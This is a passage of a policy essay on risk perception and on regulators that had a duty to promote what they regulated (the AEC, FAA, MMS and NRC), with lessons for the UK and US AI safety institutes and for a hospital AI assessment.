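Worry can also affect who gets involved in AI safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The later survey used slightly different wording, and AI had improved a great deal in between, but much of the gap is probably because people who are already worried about AI risk are more likely to attend an event about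 it. A safety group that recruited from this audience would get people with very unusual estimates of the risk.

Hiring a few hopeful people might well improve the discussion in an office where everyone is frightened, and someone could defend the benefit requirement as a correction for this fear. But that is an argument for a mixture of views, and it applies equally to hiring doubters at an enthusiastic company. Requiring everyone to hold the same belief would make the mixture harder to get.

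One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. In *On optimism and pessimism* (2024), Haggstrom treats both attitudes as distortions of the evidence but asks which is worse. Too much optimism could lead people to build unsafe systems, while too much pessimism could make them give up. He thinks the answer depends on what people are pessimistic about. If companies and governments believe that their rivals will never hold back, they have less reason to hold back themselves, so the belief can be self-fulfilling. Pessimism about the technical problem of making AI safe is less likely to be self-fulfilling, because researchers will probably keep working on the problem out of interest.

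Haggstrom worries most about people who are optimistic about the technical problem but pessimistic about cooperation, since they will want to race. So an employer would need to know which problems someone expects people to solve, not just whether they are hopeful about AI.

### Does knowledge explain the optimism?

Experts might see less risk because they understand AI better, and there is a little evidence for this. *Knowledge, Attitude, Benefits, Risks, Barriers, Professional Impact, and Preparedness of Nursing Students* reports that nursing students who knew more about AI saw more benefit in it, but the correlation was only 0.22. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Germans who rated themselves as more ready to understand and use AI saw somewhat more benefit and somewhat less risk.

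Other evidence points the opposite way. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about a catastrophe. This could be another selection effect, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. But it suggests that someone can know how to build or use AI without knowing much about how it might go wrong.

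### Would separate estimates help?

An obvious remedy, having people estimate risks and benefits separately, made almost no difference when Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues tested a version of it in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (2020). About 600 Swedish adults rated 64 activities, from reading a book to taking ecstasy. One group rated only the risks, another only the benefits, and a third both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.86 when different people made the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people made both.

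The result is less discouraging than it looks, because for most people reading a book really is both safer and better than taking ecstasy. A list like this would produce a strong inverse correlation even if everyone judged perfectly. The participants also gave general impressions on a seven-point scale rather than estimating the probability of a defined event, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a hospital for a week. A question that specific might leave less room for a general feeling to influence the answer.

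The evidence for slowing down is somewhat better. The Australian students linked risk and benefit less closely without time pressure. In a second study, of 41 students, Skagerlund and colleagues found a weaker link among those who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The finding barely held after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, and 41 people is too few to be confident in it.

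When the health official assesses an AI system for hospitals, she could ask one team to estimate the chance of specific failures and another to estimate how many patients the system would help. She could give both teams enough time and have everyone write down their figures before discussing them. Staff who love the system will still let that feeling influence their estimates, whichever question they get, so she should also include someone on each team who doesn't love it.

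## What happened when regulators had to promote what they regulated?

An agency's legal duty to promote the industry it regulates is different from an official's private belief in the industry's benefits. An inspector could be required to help companies build reactors while thinking nuclear power was pointless, or could love nuclear power while working for an agency whose only duty was safety. So the history of regulators is fairly direct evidence about what happens when promotion is part of the job, but only indirect evidence about what happens when officials are hopeful.

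### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: running the nuclear weapons programme, encouraging companies to use nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000), an official history, calls these jobs "inseparable and incompatible" in many respects. The government was in a hurry to develop nuclear power, mainly because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that "unnecessary regulation" would stop a great benefit to mankind before it got started. But the commissioners also knew that a bad accident could destroy the industry, so wanting nuclear power to succeed gave them a reason to care about safety.

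In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure it could run safely there. While the staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted the AEC wouldn't ordinarily issue such a permit, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

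After the reactor reached full power, a fault in its cooling system melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, add that no radiation escaped and that the accident didn't seriously test the reactor's layers of protection. Someone could therefore cite the accident as proof either that the experts were right to worry or that the AEC was right to go ahead.

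Thomas Murray cast the vote against the permit. He had warned in 1953 that America was in a "nuclear power race" with very high stakes. The experts' report worried him so much that he described it to the chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. Murray clearly thought nuclear power was important, so that belief can't fully explain why his colleagues approved the permit. They were also under pressure from Congress, where some members wanted the government to build reactors itself if companies didn't do so quickly.

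A later episode reflects worse on the AEC. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers used a small model to test the emergency system that floods an overheating reactor with water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break that had let the original coolant escape. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the test didn't prove that real systems would fail. But Walker reports that the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional overseers. At the time, power companies were demanding faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor. An agency that didn't also promote nuclear power would have had much less reason to hide the results.

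The AEC did impose many safety requirements over the industry's protests, and in 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity the agency allowed in liquid waste. In Walker's judgement, the AEC considered the industry's growth a more immediate concern than safety, though not a more important one.

By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate promoting it from regulating it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nixon hoped that a separate agency would license reactors faster. Congress gave promotion to a new energy research agency and safety to the NRC, and both agencies opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

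Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised the NRC for putting licensing ahead of safety and found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key offices. The new law hadn't immediately changed the staff's habits. Leaders could also change an agency's direction without a new law. In 1971, for example, the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political and commercial battles.

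### Aviation and offshore oil

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote aviation as well as make it safe. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics then attacked the FAA's double role, as Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, found that the fire had started among oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had prepared and packed improperly. It blamed the contractor, the airline, and the FAA, which hadn't required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The FAA's failure was serious, but it could have had many causes besides the agency's duty to promote airlines.

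Congress acted before these findings came out in August 1997. In October 1996 it passed the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which made safety and security the FAA's highest priority and removed some of the wording about promotion. The FAA kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The House and Senate negotiators explained that they wanted to address "any public perceptions" of a conflict, and didn't intend to change the agency's organisation or functions. Congress hardly separated promotion from regulation, so we would learn very little about the effects of separating them by comparing air safety before and after 1996.

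The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department created in 1982, regulated safety on offshore oil rigs and also collected the government's income from leases and royalties. These roles conflicted because more drilling meant more revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the presidential commission that investigated, which said the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start.

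The commission also found that the MMS lacked money, technical expertise and adequate regulations. According to Grossman (2011), it found that oversight hadn't kept up as companies drilled in deeper water, and that government attempts to strengthen oversight had met intense resistance. The companies also made engineering and management mistakes. An agency responsible only for safety might have missed the same problems if it had too few engineers. Nor did the incentive depend on private belief, since a director who thought oil was ruining the planet would still have had to collect royalties.

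By late 2011 the Obama administration had replaced the MMS with three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bodies into a new Marine Minerals Administration, according to Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). Revenue collection stays separate.

The department said the merger would improve coordination while keeping all existing protections. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), the energy lawyer Jim Noe calls the merger a long-discussed efficiency measure, not a response to pressure from the oil industry. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office, reports that leading Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight. It's too early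 to know whether it will make drilling more dangerous.

### Did the nuclear regulator forget the benefits?

The NRC's critics think the separation created a different problem. When a regulator blocks a reactor, the electricity may come from a coal plant instead, and air pollution from coal kills people. Suppose an extra year of safety review prevents one death on average over a reactor's lifetime, but a coal plant that runs in the meantime kills ten people. The review leads to nine more deaths overall, yet a regulator who counts only deaths from radiation will record one life saved. Ignoring the benefits lost to delay when deciding how fast to develop AI is the same mistake.

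President Trump made a version of this argument in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an executive order of May 2025. He accuses the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and ignoring the risks of other kinds of energy. He says that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, and that the NRC has authorised only a fraction of that number since. But the NRC opened in 1975, so the earlier period includes three years when it was already the regulator.

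There is some evidence for the critics. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, while the second took 13 and opened well after Three Mile Island. In a 1994 study, consultants found that NRC inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of plant employees surveyed reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. Power companies paid for the study, but a year later the NRC's own inspector general confirmed part of the complaint, finding that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the problems that mattered most for safety.

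Licensing had already slowed while the AEC was promoting nuclear power. Longstreth and colleagues say the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Walker gives a smaller increase, from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. Both attribute the delays to the number of applications growing much faster than the staff. Orders for new reactors had also slowed before Three Mile Island.

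Congress expected a nuclear revival in the 2000s, and the NRC expanded. Between 2005 and 2010 it added about a third to its staff, and its annual budget went up from $669 million to over $1 billion. By 2010 companies had applied to build 28 reactors, but they started construction on only four. A recession had reduced demand for electricity, shale gas had become very cheap, and there weren't enough skilled workers. New security rules and regulatory practices also raised costs, but the NRC couldn't have changed the price of gas, however much it supported nuclear power.

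The critics are right that somebody should count the harm from blocking a reactor, but they have much less evidence that companies built so few reactors mainly because the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power. The NRC also wasn't consistently strict. In 1997 Congress's auditors criticised it for tolerating declining performance at some plants, while power companies were complaining about harsh inspectors.

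### The ADVANCE Act

In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that the agency would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. An early draft of the bill would have gone further and made improving "the general welfare" part of the NRC's legal mission, but Congress dropped those words.

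The agency's lawyers inferred from this that Congress wanted only a modest change. Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, concluded that the NRC still had no promotional role and couldn't weigh wider social benefits when deciding whether a reactor was safe. The NRC's chair agreed. In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, Hanson (2025) pointed out that the word "unnecessarily" implies that some limits are necessary. He also warned that the public can change its mind within a few years about what benefits society.

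The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, had asked the NRC to go further and consider the harm from a fossil-fuel plant that might replace a reactor. In *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, the institute describes the purpose of the whole Act as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy.

In January 2025 the commissioners approved a mission statement under which the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Trump's order that May went further by requiring the NRC to revise its rules with a focus on balancing safety against the benefits for the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In June Trump dismissed Hanson, the first time a president had removed a sitting commissioner, as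 the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* notes. The timing doesn't prove that Hanson's reading of the Act was the reason.

By July 2026 the NRC was working on more than 25 sets of new rules. Nobody yet knows whether the rules will get reactors built sooner or make them more dangerous. Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing, but they recommend narrow changes. They worry that sweeping changes could slow the agency while everyone learns the new system, and could erode the public trust in nuclear power that investors rely on.

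The argument over the Act often confuses two instructions that officials could be given. One is to consider everyone their decision affects, including people who would breathe smoke from a coal plant if a reactor were refused. The other is to meet a target, such as approving ten reactors by 2030. Officials following the first instruction could still refuse a dangerous reactor, but a target would put them in trouble if they refused too many. The AEC's record is a warning mainly about the second kind of instruction.

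### How much three disasters can prove

The AEC, the FAA and the MMS are famous examples because something went wrong, but disasters also happen under regulators with no duty to promote their industry, as Three Mile Island did. Suppose there are 40 regulators, half of which have that duty, and three in each half suffer a disaster. Someone who studied only the three promoters with disasters would find a conflict of interest every time, even though the duty had made no difference. To measure its effect, we would need to know how often regulators with and without the duty fail, which these histories don't show.

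All three agencies are also American, and each had other problems, such as too few staff or a new technology that nobody fully understood. Their histories are better evidence of how a conflict between promoting and regulating can affect decisions than of how often it does harm. Vance gave the programme's importance as a reason for an unusual permit, and the AEC hid a bad test result when it was politically inconvenient. Both could happen at another agency.

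### The UK and US AI institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, describe the renaming as part of a wider shift in British policy from governing AI to speeding up its growth. The government had published a plan for AI's opportunities in January 2025, and that June it delayed or dropped its planned AI bill.

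Ministers said that the renamed institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not bias or free speech. Its stated mission was still to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and it had no duty to promote the industry. But it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where other offices under the same minister were trying to attract AI investment and spread the use of AI.

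The United States brought AI safety testing and the promotion of its AI industry closer together in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre was to test AI systems for dangers to national security, such as help with biological weapons, and to develop voluntary standards with companies. The department also told it to guard against foreign regulation that would unnecessarily burden American technology companies.

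The new names are weak evidence of how either institute behaves. The FAA's mandate changed in 1996 without any intended change in its work, and an AI institute could likewise keep running the same tests under a different name. Neither institute was a regulator that could license or block a model, so neither could have repeated the AEC's decision about Detroit.

The AEC's cooling test is a closer parallel. Suppose testers at the American centre find that a leading company's model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, while their colleagues are trying to persuade another government not to regulate such models. Publishing the result would undermine the colleagues' argument, and a manager could easily delay publication by asking for one more round of tests. A rule that set in advance when testers must report results, and to whom, would make such a delay harder.

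Splitting an institute in two also has drawbacks. When congressional staff considered a separate nuclear regulator after the Detroit dispute, they advised against it mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. An AI testing body could have the same difficulty, particularly if it also rejected applicants for their views on AI's benefits. Separating the duties doesn't require rejecting them, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can still work in an office whose only job is to find out what might go wrong.

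Suppose the health official's ministry wants half of all hospitals to use AI by 2030. She could give that target to one office and the safety tests to another, and let the testers publish without the first office's approval. The minister could then weigh the dangers against the number of patients who would miss out if the ministry waited. That would answer the NRC's critics without giving the testers a reason to want a particular result.
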